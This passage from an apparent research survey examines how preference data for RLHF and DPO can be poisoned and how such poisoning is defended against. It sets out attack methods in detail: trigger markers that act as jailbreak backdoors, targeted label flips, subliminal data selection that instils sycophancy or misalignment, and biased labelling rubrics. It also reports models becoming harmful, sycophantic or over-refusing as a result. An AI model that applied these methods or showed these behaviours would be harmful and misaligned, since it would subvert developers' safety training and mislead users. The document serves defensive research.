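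| 300 flips in 42,000 comparisons | Flip rate on the topic | Observed preference | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over the whole dataset | 0.7% | 89.4% | 2.14 |
| All on the topic | 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

This would barely change the model's overall accuracy. Suppose the reward model ranks 74% of held-out pairs correctly, but a complete reversal on the topic reduces that to 26% for pairs on the topic. If the topic also makes up 1.2% of the test, overall accuracy falls by about 0.6 points, which is less than the ordinary sampling error on a test of 2,200 pairs.

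The calculation assumes the reward model learns the topic separately from everything else. But the other 41,500 comparisons also teach the model that hurting animals is bad, which may make its judgments on the topic harder to reverse. The flipped labels could also affect its judgments on related subjects.

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tested a much larger topic. They took 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, of which a quarter contained hate speech according to a classifier, and flipped between 25% and 100% of the labels in that quarter. They then trained two small reward models:

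| Share of the topic's labels flipped | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Flipping every label on the topic, about 1,550 comparisons, lowered GPT-2's overall accuracy by only 3.3 points. But the corrupted reward models generally gave higher scores to text related to the topic than the clean models did.

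The researchers then trained GPT-2 policies of three sizes with these reward models. A clean reward model scored the policies' responses differently, and usually lower, even when only a quarter of the hate-speech labels had been flipped. Flipping that many should halve the net training signal on hate speech without reversing it, so a moderate effect makes sense. But the evidence is thin, because all the policies had fewer than a billion parameters, the largest didn't follow the pattern clearly, and the clean reward model used as judge was accurate only about two-thirds of the time.

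Concentrated errors can be accidental. If one person labels all the comparisons in a rare language and misunderstands the instructions, the resulting flips will all be in that language. An AI labeller that mislabels comparisons on one subject will probably repeat the same error thousands of times.

### Why flips add up

The mathematics is simplest for a linear reward model, which describes each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and gives it the score $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$. For one comparison, let

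$$v = \phi(x,y_c) - \phi(x,y_r)$$

be the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\theta \cdot v)$, and its gradient, which determines how training moves the weights, is

$$g = -\sigma(-\theta \cdot v)\, v$$

Flipping the label turns $v$ into $-v$, which gives

$$g_{\text{flip}} = \sigma(\theta \cdot v)\, v$$

Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the difference between the two is

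$$g_{\text{flip}} - g = \big(\sigma(\theta \cdot v) + \sigma(-\theta \cdot v)\big)\, v = v$$

A flip shifts the gradient by a vector that does not depend on the weights $\theta$, so the shift is the same throughout training. The pushes in the first section's table follow this rule. At a score gap of 2, the push of 0.12 from the correct label and the push of 0.88 from the flipped one add up to 1.

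Several flips shift the gradient by the sum of their vectors. If random error flips a share $p$ of the dataset, that sum is about $p$ times the total for all the comparisons, so the errors weaken the training signal for every feature by about the same proportion. Flips on one topic have vectors that share features, such as mentions of dogs and poison. Their sum is large in those features and small in most others, so the flips can outweigh the correct labels for those features and barely change the rest of the reward model.

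Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the corresponding result for DPO with a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is linear in its features apart from a normalising term. Each flip then shifts the gradient by $\beta v$. They also show that this result doesn't hold exactly for ordinary neural networks, where the shift generally depends on the current state of the model. For a large language model, the sum therefore explains why flips reinforce each other but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

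### A marker makes its own topic

Someone who can add text to prompts doesn't need to target an existing topic. If a rare word appears only in prompts whose labels are flipped, the flip rate for prompts with that word is 100%, however small a share of the dataset those prompts are. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied how this affects a safety reward model and the policy trained with it in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*.

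They used the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. In a random share of the comparisons, they added a marker to the prompt and flipped the label. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out pairs, with and without the marker. Accuracy here means agreement with the original label.

| Share flipped | 7B, no marker | 7B, marker | 13B, no marker | 13B, marker |
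|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Mislabelling 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 pairs, cut the smaller model's accuracy on marked prompts from 73% to 43%. Reversing every ranking made by a model with 74% accuracy would lower its accuracy to 26%, so the reversal was nearly complete when 5% of the comparisons were mislabelled. Accuracy on unmarked prompts held steady throughout, so a test using only unmarked prompts would not have detected the problem.

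The trained policy was much harder to change. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with PPO and had them answer 224 test prompts with and without the marker. A clean reward model scored the answers, with the marker removed so that it couldn't affect the scores. At both model sizes, about 5% of the comparisons had to be flipped before the policies became clearly more harmful on marked prompts.

With 3% of the labels flipped, the effect appeared in two cases. It appeared when PPO ran for a second pass, though it was weaker than with 5% flipped and one pass. It also appeared when the flips were restricted to conversations about murder, but the harmful behaviour then spread only a little to other subjects.

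Flipped labels corrupt the reward model much more easily than the policy. One reason is that the policy is rarely trained on the marker when only 0.5% of the prompts carry it. The policy also has to write a harmful response before the corrupted reward model can reward it, and the person who flipped the labels can't control what the policy writes. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may tolerate bad labels because it has to handle so much ordinary disagreement among labelers.

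Once the effect took hold, the policy gave harmful answers with the marker present, even on subjects that the flipped comparisons had never covered. Models trained only to imitate the chosen responses in the same corrupted data didn't generalise in this way. Developers rely on RLHF to generalise safe behaviour from a few examples, but it generalised harmful behaviour just as well.

The paper reports that average harmlessness on unmarked prompts didn't suffer. The scores support this, but the sample answers look less reassuring. With 10% of the labels flipped, both policies answered several unmarked prompts with only an ellipsis. A reward model for harm may not penalize that, but any user would notice it. The policies trained on clean data also did poorly, answering some of the same prompts with "Sorry, what?"

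Two assumptions made the attack easier than it might be in practice. PPO reused the prompts from the comparisons, so the marker appeared again in the second stage, and nobody checked the labels. The attack may also have been harder in other ways, because the responses came from Anthropic's old models and the researchers couldn't collect new ones from the model under attack.

### Is DPO easier to corrupt?

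DPO has no separate reward model between the labels and the policy, so one might expect it to be more sensitive. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, claim that it is, and report that flipping 0.5% of the comparisons can be enough. They used the same harmlessness data with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers to marked prompts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The results for Llama 2 show what the claim depends on:

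| Share flipped | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Flipping 0.5% of the pairs at random did almost nothing. With random flips, the effect appeared at 4% to 5%, about the same share as with PPO. Flipping 0.5% worked only when the pairs were specially selected and training made more than two passes through the data.

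The researchers selected the pairs using a model they had already trained on the clean labels. An ordinary labeller wouldn't have such a model, and a substitute might not help much, because the pairs that mattered differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Selecting particularly harmful pairs had given little advantage in Rando and Tramèr's PPO experiments, so this looks like a weakness of DPO, though random errors don't exploit it as a well-informed attacker can.

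Without a marker, the attack was far harder. Even when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose which pairs to flip, they had to flip about 25% of the comparisons. This did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random, which by the earlier formula removes all the information from the labels.

More recent experiments found a larger difference between DPO and PPO. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models first on ordinary instructions and refusals, and then on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. They checked by hand how many harmful questions the final model answered when the marker was present. With DPO, the smallest Qwen3 model gave harmful answers to 93% of marked questions when a random 1.5% of the comparisons were flipped, and to 100% when 2% were flipped. With PPO, flipping 5% had almost no effect on its own.

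| Study | Flipped comparisons | Training method | Share at which behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Marked, random | PPO | About 5% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Marked, random | PPO | No real change at 5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Marked, random | DPO | 4–5% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Marked, random | DPO | 1.5–2% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Marked, selected | DPO | 0.5% |
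| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Unmarked, selected | DPO | About 25% |

The studies measure change differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. The difference between the two PPO results is still unexplained, but the 5% figure may depend partly on the imitation training before PPO. Rando and Tramèr's policies had already learned to imitate the chosen responses in the corrupted data, while Sanderson and colleagues started from a model trained on clean refusals. When Sanderson and colleagues also corrupted a small share of those refusals, the PPO attack succeeded on the larger models, though it still failed on the smallest Qwen3 model. However, Rando and Tramèr say their attack also works when the imitation stage is clean.

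Corrupting the earlier stage also reduced the share of flipped comparisons needed to manipulate DPO. Corrupting 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals, or about 22 examples, had no visible effect after clean DPO. When 1% of the comparisons were flipped as well, the model gave harmful answers to every marked question. A developer who tests each stage with clean data in all the others can therefore find every stage safe and wrongly conclude that the full training process is safe.

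DPO isn't always so easy to manipulate. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a poisoned dataset of a kind that a developer might adopt because it improves a benchmark score. After one pass of DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned, two models favoured the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but they produced such responses to new prompts much less reliably. The Portuguese model in the previous section showed the same gap between how well it fit the pairs and what it wrote.

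DPO seems more sensitive than PPO to marked flips and clearly more sensitive to selected ones. The size of the difference is uncertain because it varies with the number of passes, the starting model and the value of $\beta$. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, made the attack stronger.

### How many flips would it take in theory?

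Experiments can show that a certain number of flips was enough for one attack, but a better attack might need fewer. Researchers use theoretical bounds to estimate the fewest flips with which any attack could succeed.

Yang and colleagues derive one from the fixed shifts. Suppose someone wants training to end at a particular policy. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the shifts from the flips must cancel the gradient $g^\dagger$ that the clean data would produce at that policy. Their model limits each response's features to a length of 1. The difference between two responses then has a length of at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The number of flips $k$ must therefore satisfy

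$$k \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

The further the clean data pulls away from the target policy, the more flips it takes. Since $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all the comparisons, doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles the bound. More clean data raises the number of flips needed without changing the percentage much. (The $\beta$ underneath is less important than it looks, because $g^\dagger$ contains the same factor.)

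This is a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. Someone who can only flip labels is limited to the existing pairs, and possibly no combination of flips adds up to the right vector. Determining whether a suitable set of flips exists is computationally hard in general. The paper's experiments used artificial data and preferences from Reddit, so they don't give a percentage for harm comparisons.

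Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, also give an upper bound on the number of flips needed. They start from the fact that a linear reward model doesn't depend on every detail of its labels. With 42,000 comparisons and 4,000 features, the labels could change in 42,000 independent ways, but at most 4,000 of these affect the trained scores. Many sets of flips therefore produce the same reward model, and some sets are much smaller than others.

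Let $\Delta$ list the changes in label probabilities that an attack makes, and let $P\Delta$ be the part of those changes that the reward model can register. Any attack with the same result must then change the labels by a total of at least

$$\frac{\|P\Delta\|_2^2}{\|P\Delta\|_\infty}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $P\Delta$, and the denominator is its largest entry in absolute value. When the model has few features compared with the number of pairs, $P\Delta$ can be much smaller than $\Delta$. In such cases the researchers found they could cut the number of flips in existing attacks considerably without weakening them. A developer therefore can't use the number of flips in a published attack to determine how many untrusted labels are safe.

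The theory assumes that the attacker can set the probability of each label precisely. That would take many labels per pair, but a pair in HH-RLHF typically has one. The bounds above also assume that the features stay fixed while the weights change.

An attacker can also add new comparisons instead of flipping existing labels. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study how many added pairs this would take. They assume the attacker has full knowledge of the training setup and can write a pair with any desired difference in features. Even so, the number of added pairs they prove sufficient grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset, for both RLHF and DPO.

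Their comparison of the two methods seems to contradict the experiments. They find that DPO becomes less susceptible than RLHF as the target policy gets further from the starting model. The reason is that their version of DPO includes an explicit pull, with strength $\lambda$, towards the starting model's parameters $\theta_\mu$. Apart from rounding, the number of added pairs needed to reach a target $\theta^\dagger$ is at least

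$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\| - \sqrt{\epsilon}\Big)^2 - \bar{n}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\bar{n}$ is the size of the existing dataset.

For a large dataset, this bound is usually uninformative. With $\lambda = 1$ and 42,000 existing comparisons, it stays below zero until the target is a distance of about 108 from the starting model. In Nika and colleagues' model, a distance of 10 can be enough to multiply the odds between two responses by $e^{20}$, the change in the first section's DPO example. They acknowledge that the bound needs a distant target or a small dataset, but they consider distant targets realistic. The result is a reason not to assume that DPO is always weaker, but it doesn't invalidate the experiments, which flipped labels in a large dataset and used no such pull on the parameters.

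### Who could do this

An attacker's options depend on which part of the data they control. In Anthropic's red-teaming task, the same person wrote the prompt and labelled the responses, so a dishonest crowdworker could have both added a marker and flipped labels. Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning the required 5% of the data is likely impractical. But Anthropic's 50 or so busiest red-team members each produced about 1.6% of the attacks on average. If the comparisons were distributed the same way, one prolific worker would have supplied more than the 0.5% that corrupted the reward model, and three or four together could have reached 5%.

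A contractor who only judges pairs written by others can't add a marker to them. Without a marker, about a quarter of the dataset had to be flipped to make a model harmful in general, which is far more than one person would normally label. A narrow topic would be more vulnerable, especially if few people label it.

Users can also supply labels when a company trains on feedback from its chatbot. Like the red-team workers, they write the prompts and judge the answers, but the company usually knows less about them. Rando and Tramèr warn that using such feedback automatically could make bad labels harder to catch. But on a popular service, one user contributes a tiny share of the data, so supplying even 0.5% of it would take a large coordinated group, unless the company uses only a small part of its feedback.

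A training platform is in the strongest position to flip labels because it can see and change every comparison. Entezami and Naseh consider a company that sends its data to a dishonest platform or installs a tampered copy of an open-source training tool. The company's own files would remain correct because the labels would be flipped only during training. The researchers report more than 8 million downloads of one such tool, TRL, though they don't suggest that anyone has tampered with it. Whoever publishes a preference dataset has similar power over everyone who trains on it without checking the labels.

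Sanderson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct, has no preference labels to flip. Harm can rarely be checked this way, so developers still depend on someone's judgement at some point. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, criticise earlier methods for coping with bad labels because they concentrate on random error, and propose a defence against deliberate flips.

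All these experiments simulated attacks using public data, and none targeted a deployed model. They show what flipped labels could do under certain conditions, but they don't document anyone deliberately flipping harm labels in a commercial system. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, because a marked attack would leave ordinary test results unchanged and companies seldom publish their comparisons. The 2019 accident with GPT-2 did reverse a model's training, but a bug caused it.

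## Manipulation in which no label is false

A reviewer can catch a flipped label, such as one that rates talking to a dog's owner as more harmful than drugging the dog. But a dataset can steer a model even if the reviewer would accept every label in it. Someone may have chosen which honest comparisons to keep, an AI labeller's leanings may have affected its choices, or the labeller's instructions may define harm in a slanted way.

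### Keeping only some of the comparisons

Suppose a developer has thousands of comparisons about quarrels between neighbours, and the chosen response is less harmful in every one. In some, that response also flatters the user, with an opening such as "You're right to be furious". Someone who keeps only those comparisons can teach the model to flatter people without changing any labels.

A careful reader might spot that pattern, but Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that the pattern doesn't have to be visible. Their method, logit-linear selection, uses a language model to estimate how well each comparison fits a chosen trait, and keeps the ones that fit best. They applied it to ordinary preference data. The team removed examples directly related to the trait, according to Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture of the same title by one of the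 researchers. Models trained on the rest still acquired the trait. Some came to favor a particular animal, some replied in a foreign language after training on English text, and some adopted the persona of an evil ruler.

Small leanings can add up in the same way as flips. In a linear reward model, each comparison pushes the weights along its feature difference $v_i$. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 that corresponds to the trait. The comparison then leans towards the trait by $u \cdot v_i$, and the leanings add up:

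$$u \cdot \sum_i v_i = \sum_i u \cdot v_i$$

Suppose each push has length 1 and a component of only 0.02 in the direction of the trait. If the remaining parts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and $n$ of them add up to a length of only about $\sqrt{n}$.

| Comparisons | Push towards the trait | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 25,000 | 500 | 158 |

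A reviewer who reads 100 of these comparisons will find almost nothing but unrelated content, while training on all 25,000 moves the model mainly towards the trait. Without selection, some comparisons would lean the other way and cancel much of this. (Real comparisons also share other directions, such as helpfulness, so the model would learn those too.)

Aden-Ali and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They assume that a model's log-probability for a response is roughly the product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and response. Training on comparisons that fit an instruction should then resemble giving the model that instruction permanently. If different models represent text in similar ways, the same comparisons should also work on models other than the one used to select them, and in the experiments they did. The explanation is plausible, but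 *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of Stanford reading-group slides, lists as an open question whether this structure causes the effects.

### Selecting for sycophancy and misalignment

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried the method on two traits that matter more for safety: sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and a wish to harm people, which they call misalignment. For each trait, they used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 of about 740,000 comparisons from Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset. They used DPO to train five models on the selected comparisons, and on 25,000 random ones as a control.

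The sycophancy test consisted of 500 factual questions in which the user suggested an answer but admitted to being unsure. The score was the model's accuracy when the suggestion was right minus its accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, so a model that ignored suggestions would score about zero. The misalignment score was the number of answers to 35 open-ended questions that GPT-4o rated as badly misaligned but still reasonably coherent. Training on the selected comparisons increased the intended trait relative to both the starting model and the random control. The effect also appeared in models unrelated to the small model that selected the comparisons.

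These results don't quite prove that a reviewer would have accepted every label. Nobody changed the labels, but the researchers don't report checking the ones they selected. A search for comparisons that fit an evil persona may well find existing mistakes, where a labeller chose the nastier response. The researchers also cut every response to its first 20 tokens, which a reviewer would notice immediately.

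Selection doesn't work on every dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that selecting pairs for sycophancy worked on Tulu 2.5 but had no meaningful effect on delta-learning data, where the stronger of two models always supplies the chosen response. Perhaps those pairs all differ in similar ways, which would leave fewer other tendencies to select for.

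### Would anyone notice?

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers directly in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built thousands of small datasets of prompts and responses that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. Machine learning researchers who read examples from 64 of the datasets identified a behaviour that the data would cause in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model did so in 86% of trials on the same datasets. Models learn from these datasets by imitation, so the figures may not apply to comparisons, but they suggest that an AI reviewer would be more useful than a human one.

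Hu and colleagues tried to detect the trait from the dataset as a whole. Their method, SALVE, searches for a written instruction that would make an untrained model favour the chosen responses. If the comparisons teach a model to agree with people, an instruction to agree with people should make the labels easier to predict. An AI auditor reads the resulting instruction and makes five guesses about how training will change the model. Hu and colleagues ran the auditor ten times on each instruction and counted how often one of the guesses was right.

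For almost every model, at least one of three searches produced an instruction that revealed the trait. Individual searches were less reliable. With the sycophancy data, the auditor was right at least eight times out of ten for nine of the 15 instructions, but no more than once for five others. With random comparisons, the auditor almost never named either trait. The main exception was a search that returned an empty instruction, for which the auditor guessed sycophancy four times out of ten, presumably because sycophancy is a common fault.

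A developer would therefore need to run the search several times, and finding nothing wouldn't prove that the data are clean. The tests also favoured the method, because the whole dataset had been selected for one strong trait. In real data, a more prominent trait could mask a weak one. Hu and colleagues did test dilution, using number sequences written by a model with a favourite animal. As they mixed in unrelated numbers, SALVE stopped finding the animal at about the same point as the trained model stopped picking up the preference, which is encouraging.

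### An AI labeller's leanings

A labeller with an unwanted trait could have a similar influence without anyone selecting the data. Each label carries only one bit of information, but 30,000 labels can carry as much as 3,750 characters of plain text, far more than is needed to express a liking for cats.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a student and a judge. The student wrote number sequences without special instructions, while the judge was told to love cats, lions or pandas. For each prompt, the researchers used the judge's internal probabilities to pick a chosen and a rejected sequence from five candidates. No label could be false, because no sequence of numbers is better than another. They trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO, then asked it to pick a favourite from five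 animals.

There were two controls, a neutral judge and the biased judge's labels with chosen and rejected swapped. The table gives the change in the student's liking for the animal relative to the neutral judge, on a scale derived from the probabilities of its answers:

| Animal | Judge's labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
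| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

For cats and lions, training on the original labels and training on the reversed labels moved the student in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the order of the pair carried the signal. The effect for pandas was tiny. The abstract says that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds of training, but this held only when the student imitated the chosen sequences. With DPO, the difference shrank in the second round for all three animals.

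An AI labeller normally names the response it prefers. In this test, the researchers instead used the judge's probabilities for the five sequences, both to choose which two formed the pair and to label which of them it preferred. They also ran a smaller test in which the judge had to name a winner. The next table shows how often the student trained on the judge's labels favoured the animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did. With no effect, this would be about 50%.

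| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, told to love the animal | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Names a winner, told to love the animal | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Names a winner, trained and told to love the animal | 2% | 84% | 62% |

Magistrali and colleagues describe the second row as robustness against hidden transfer. That seems too generous, because 0% means the swapped labels produced the greater liking for cats on every question. The questions were all variations of a single question, so one accident of training could have caused this. Either way, a judge that named its choices didn't transfer its liking reliably. Every trait in the study was a preference for an animal, not a safety behaviour.

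### Rewriting the labeller's instructions

AI labellers usually work from a rubric, a written set of criteria for picking the better response. (The principles in Constitutional AI serve the same purpose.) A developer can check a rubric by measuring how often its labels match those in a trusted dataset. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rubric can pass this check and still skew the labels on other data.

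Their "biased rubric search" automatically rewrites a rubric and looks for versions that do well on one dataset but badly on another. In the most striking case, the first was PKU-SafeRLHF and the second was RMB, a benchmark for reward models. They tested the result on 1,000 new pairs from each:

| Labeller | PKU-SafeRLHF, original rubric | PKU-SafeRLHF, biased rubric | RMB, original rubric | RMB, biased rubric |
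|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.7% | 68.2% | 82.2% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 68.9% | 73.1% | 54.3% |

All three labellers did better on the dataset used for the check, but on RMB, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 27.9 points, to a little above chance. The search had used only Qwen3-14B's judgements, but the rubric also lowered the other two labellers' accuracy on RMB. Ordinary over-tuning doesn't explain the drop, since a rubric tuned only for PKU-SafeRLHF raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RMB to 85.0%.

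If a user means harm, the biased rubric ranks a plain refusal as safer than any response that elaborates on the topic, even to explain what is wrong with the request. When someone asks how to poison the neighbour's dog, "No" would therefore beat a refusal which explains that poisoning a dog is cruel and illegal. Many reviewers would accept that ranking, but the original rubric would probably reverse it, because it rewards clear boundaries and safer alternatives. The labels apply the biased rubric correctly, although they are wrong by RMB's standard. In blind comparisons of the rubrics, both people and AI evaluators tended to prefer the biased versions, though each evaluator made only 30 judgements per pair.

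The 27.9-point fall is an extreme result. With other combinations of harmlessness datasets, the search lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 7.1, 3.2 and 1.6 points. When Ding and colleagues repeated the search with a smaller Gemma model as the labeller, its accuracy on RMB fell by 12.6 points.

Even the rubric with the 7.1-point drop, which did worse on PKU-SafeRLHF than on HH-RLHF, affected the models trained on its labels. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs from each dataset under both the original and the biased rubric, then used DPO to train a Llama model that lacked the usual safety restrictions. An AI judge preferred the model trained on the biased labels in only 41.7% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and 33.7% on HH-RLHF, even though the rubric had passed its check on HH-RLHF. In the researchers' example, the affected model refused harmless questions or gave very short replies,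 so the damage was over-refusal rather than dangerous help.

A rubric can do harm even on the dataset where its accuracy had held up, because accuracy doesn't determine which labels are wrong. Two labellers that each match 70% of a dataset's labels can disagree with each other on up to 60% of the pairs if they make their mistakes on different pairs. One labeller's mistakes may be scattered, while the other's all favour short refusals.

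Checking a rubric on a second benchmark doesn't necessarily help. The rubric that failed on RMB also passed on the safety part of RewardBench, where Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.2%.

### How far this applies to harm comparisons

The rubric experiments used harm comparisons, so their results apply most directly here. The selection experiments produced harmful behaviour by selecting from general preference data, and none of these studies tested whether selecting from a harmlessness dataset would do the same.

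The size of the dataset would make that harder. Hu and colleagues kept 3.4% of their comparisons. If leanings towards a trait follow a bell curve, the 3.4% that lean furthest towards it are on average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean of the whole dataset. Keeping the same share of HH-RLHF's 42,000 harmlessness comparisons would leave only about 1,400. Keeping half would leave 21,000, but they would average only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and a developer might ask why half the data was missing.

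Many harm comparisons, including most of Meta's for Llama 2, pair two safe responses or two unsafe ones, which leaves a lot of room for a labeller's own preferences. When two responses are about equally harmful, a labeller can consistently choose the more flattering or the more evasive one, and a reviewer would have little reason to object.

Mixing labellers should help if their leanings differ. In the earlier example, each comparison leaned towards the trait by 0.02. If only one label in ten comes from the labeller with that leaning, and the other labellers have no leaning in common, the average falls to 0.002. Over 25,000 comparisons, the push towards the trait is then 50, against 158 for everything else. Mixing helps less when labellers use the same rubric, because they share its slant. When Ding and colleagues took a majority vote among Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3, all using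 the biased rubric, accuracy on RMB recovered by only 2.2 points. A mixture of people and AI labellers would have the same weakness if they all followed the same instructions, though none of these studies tested such a mixture.

The training method may matter too. In these experiments, the final model learned by imitation or directly from preference data, through DPO or a similar method, rather than through RLHF with a separate reward model. Flipped labels often had less effect on policies trained with PPO than on those trained with DPO. The same could be true of subtler leanings, but that is a guess.

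Similar effects can arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it less honest, which Anthropic found only after releasing the model. That case didn't involve harm comparisons. A closer one is OLMo 3, an open model that became more sycophantic during DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces this to a teacher model, whose tendency to agree with users passed to the student through neutral pairs. Six other preference-training methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect on the sycophancy, although the same technique worked well against other unwanted behaviours.

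## Finding and withstanding bad labels

A developer can guard against bad labels during labelling, before training, during training and after training. Each defence assumes something about how bad labels arise, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### Making labels harder to corrupt

The simplest protection is to ask several people about each pair and keep the majority's answer. Suppose each honest labeller is wrong about one comparison in five, independently of the others, while colluding labellers always give the wrong answer. With five labellers per pair, the majority is wrong this often:

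| Colluders among the five | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 100% |

Two colluders can do a lot of damage because they need only one honest mistake to win the vote.

Assigning labellers at random makes it hard for colluders to judge the same pair of responses. This matters most for attacks that use a marker. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which one labeller both writes the marked prompts and ranks the responses, and so can mislabel every marked prompt. If three random labellers judged each pair instead, and 5% of all labellers were colluding, the majority would be wrong on about 15% of marked prompts, compared with 10% of other prompts. The reward model would therefore still learn the right order for both.

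If different people write the prompts and rank the responses, an attacker who ranks responses can change only the labels. Kusaka and colleagues call this arguably the most realistic kind of attacker. Such an attacker could still target a narrow topic, such as poisoning dogs.

Repeating some comparisons catches labellers who click carelessly, but not someone who deliberately reverses every label about dogs, since that person will give the same wrong answer the second time. Comparisons with known answers would catch that person only if some of those comparisons were about dogs.

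All of these methods cost money. Collecting three labels rather than one for each of Anthropic's 42,000 harmlessness comparisons would have required 84,000 extra judgements, and the same money could have been spent on new prompts.

### Auditing a finished dataset

HH-RLHF and many other datasets already exist, usually with one label per pair, so developers have to look for errors afterwards. In July 2026, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, described an audit that compares each label with the labels on similar prompts:

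1. For each comparison, the audit finds the 15 others with the most similar prompts.
2. A language model sees the two responses and gives a probability to the human's choice.
3. The model does this again with one of the similar comparisons, including its label, as an example. It repeats this for all 15.
4. The audit flags comparisons whose probability changed unusually, in either direction.
5. An AI arbitrator reads each flagged comparison next to the neighbour that lowered its probability most, and decides whether either label is objectively wrong.

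The model finds some flagged labels plausible until it is given people's labels for similar prompts, which reduce the flagged label's probability by a factor of about four on average. It rates other flagged labels as unlikely even without that information.

The audit flagged 450 of the 8,552 comparisons in the HH-RLHF test split. The arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed 191 errors, some of them among the neighbours. In one mislabelled comparison, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home. The chosen response suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected one advises against driving and offers to call an Uber.

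The audit finds labeling errors at a higher rate than random checks but misses most of them. Gemini rejected the labels on 31.5% of the flagged comparisons and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. If the random rate holds for the whole test split, Gemini would reject about 1,570 labels, and about 140 of those are in the flagged comparisons.

It's also unclear how many of the 191 are really errors. Song and colleagues added two more arbitrators, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Any two arbitrators agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs.

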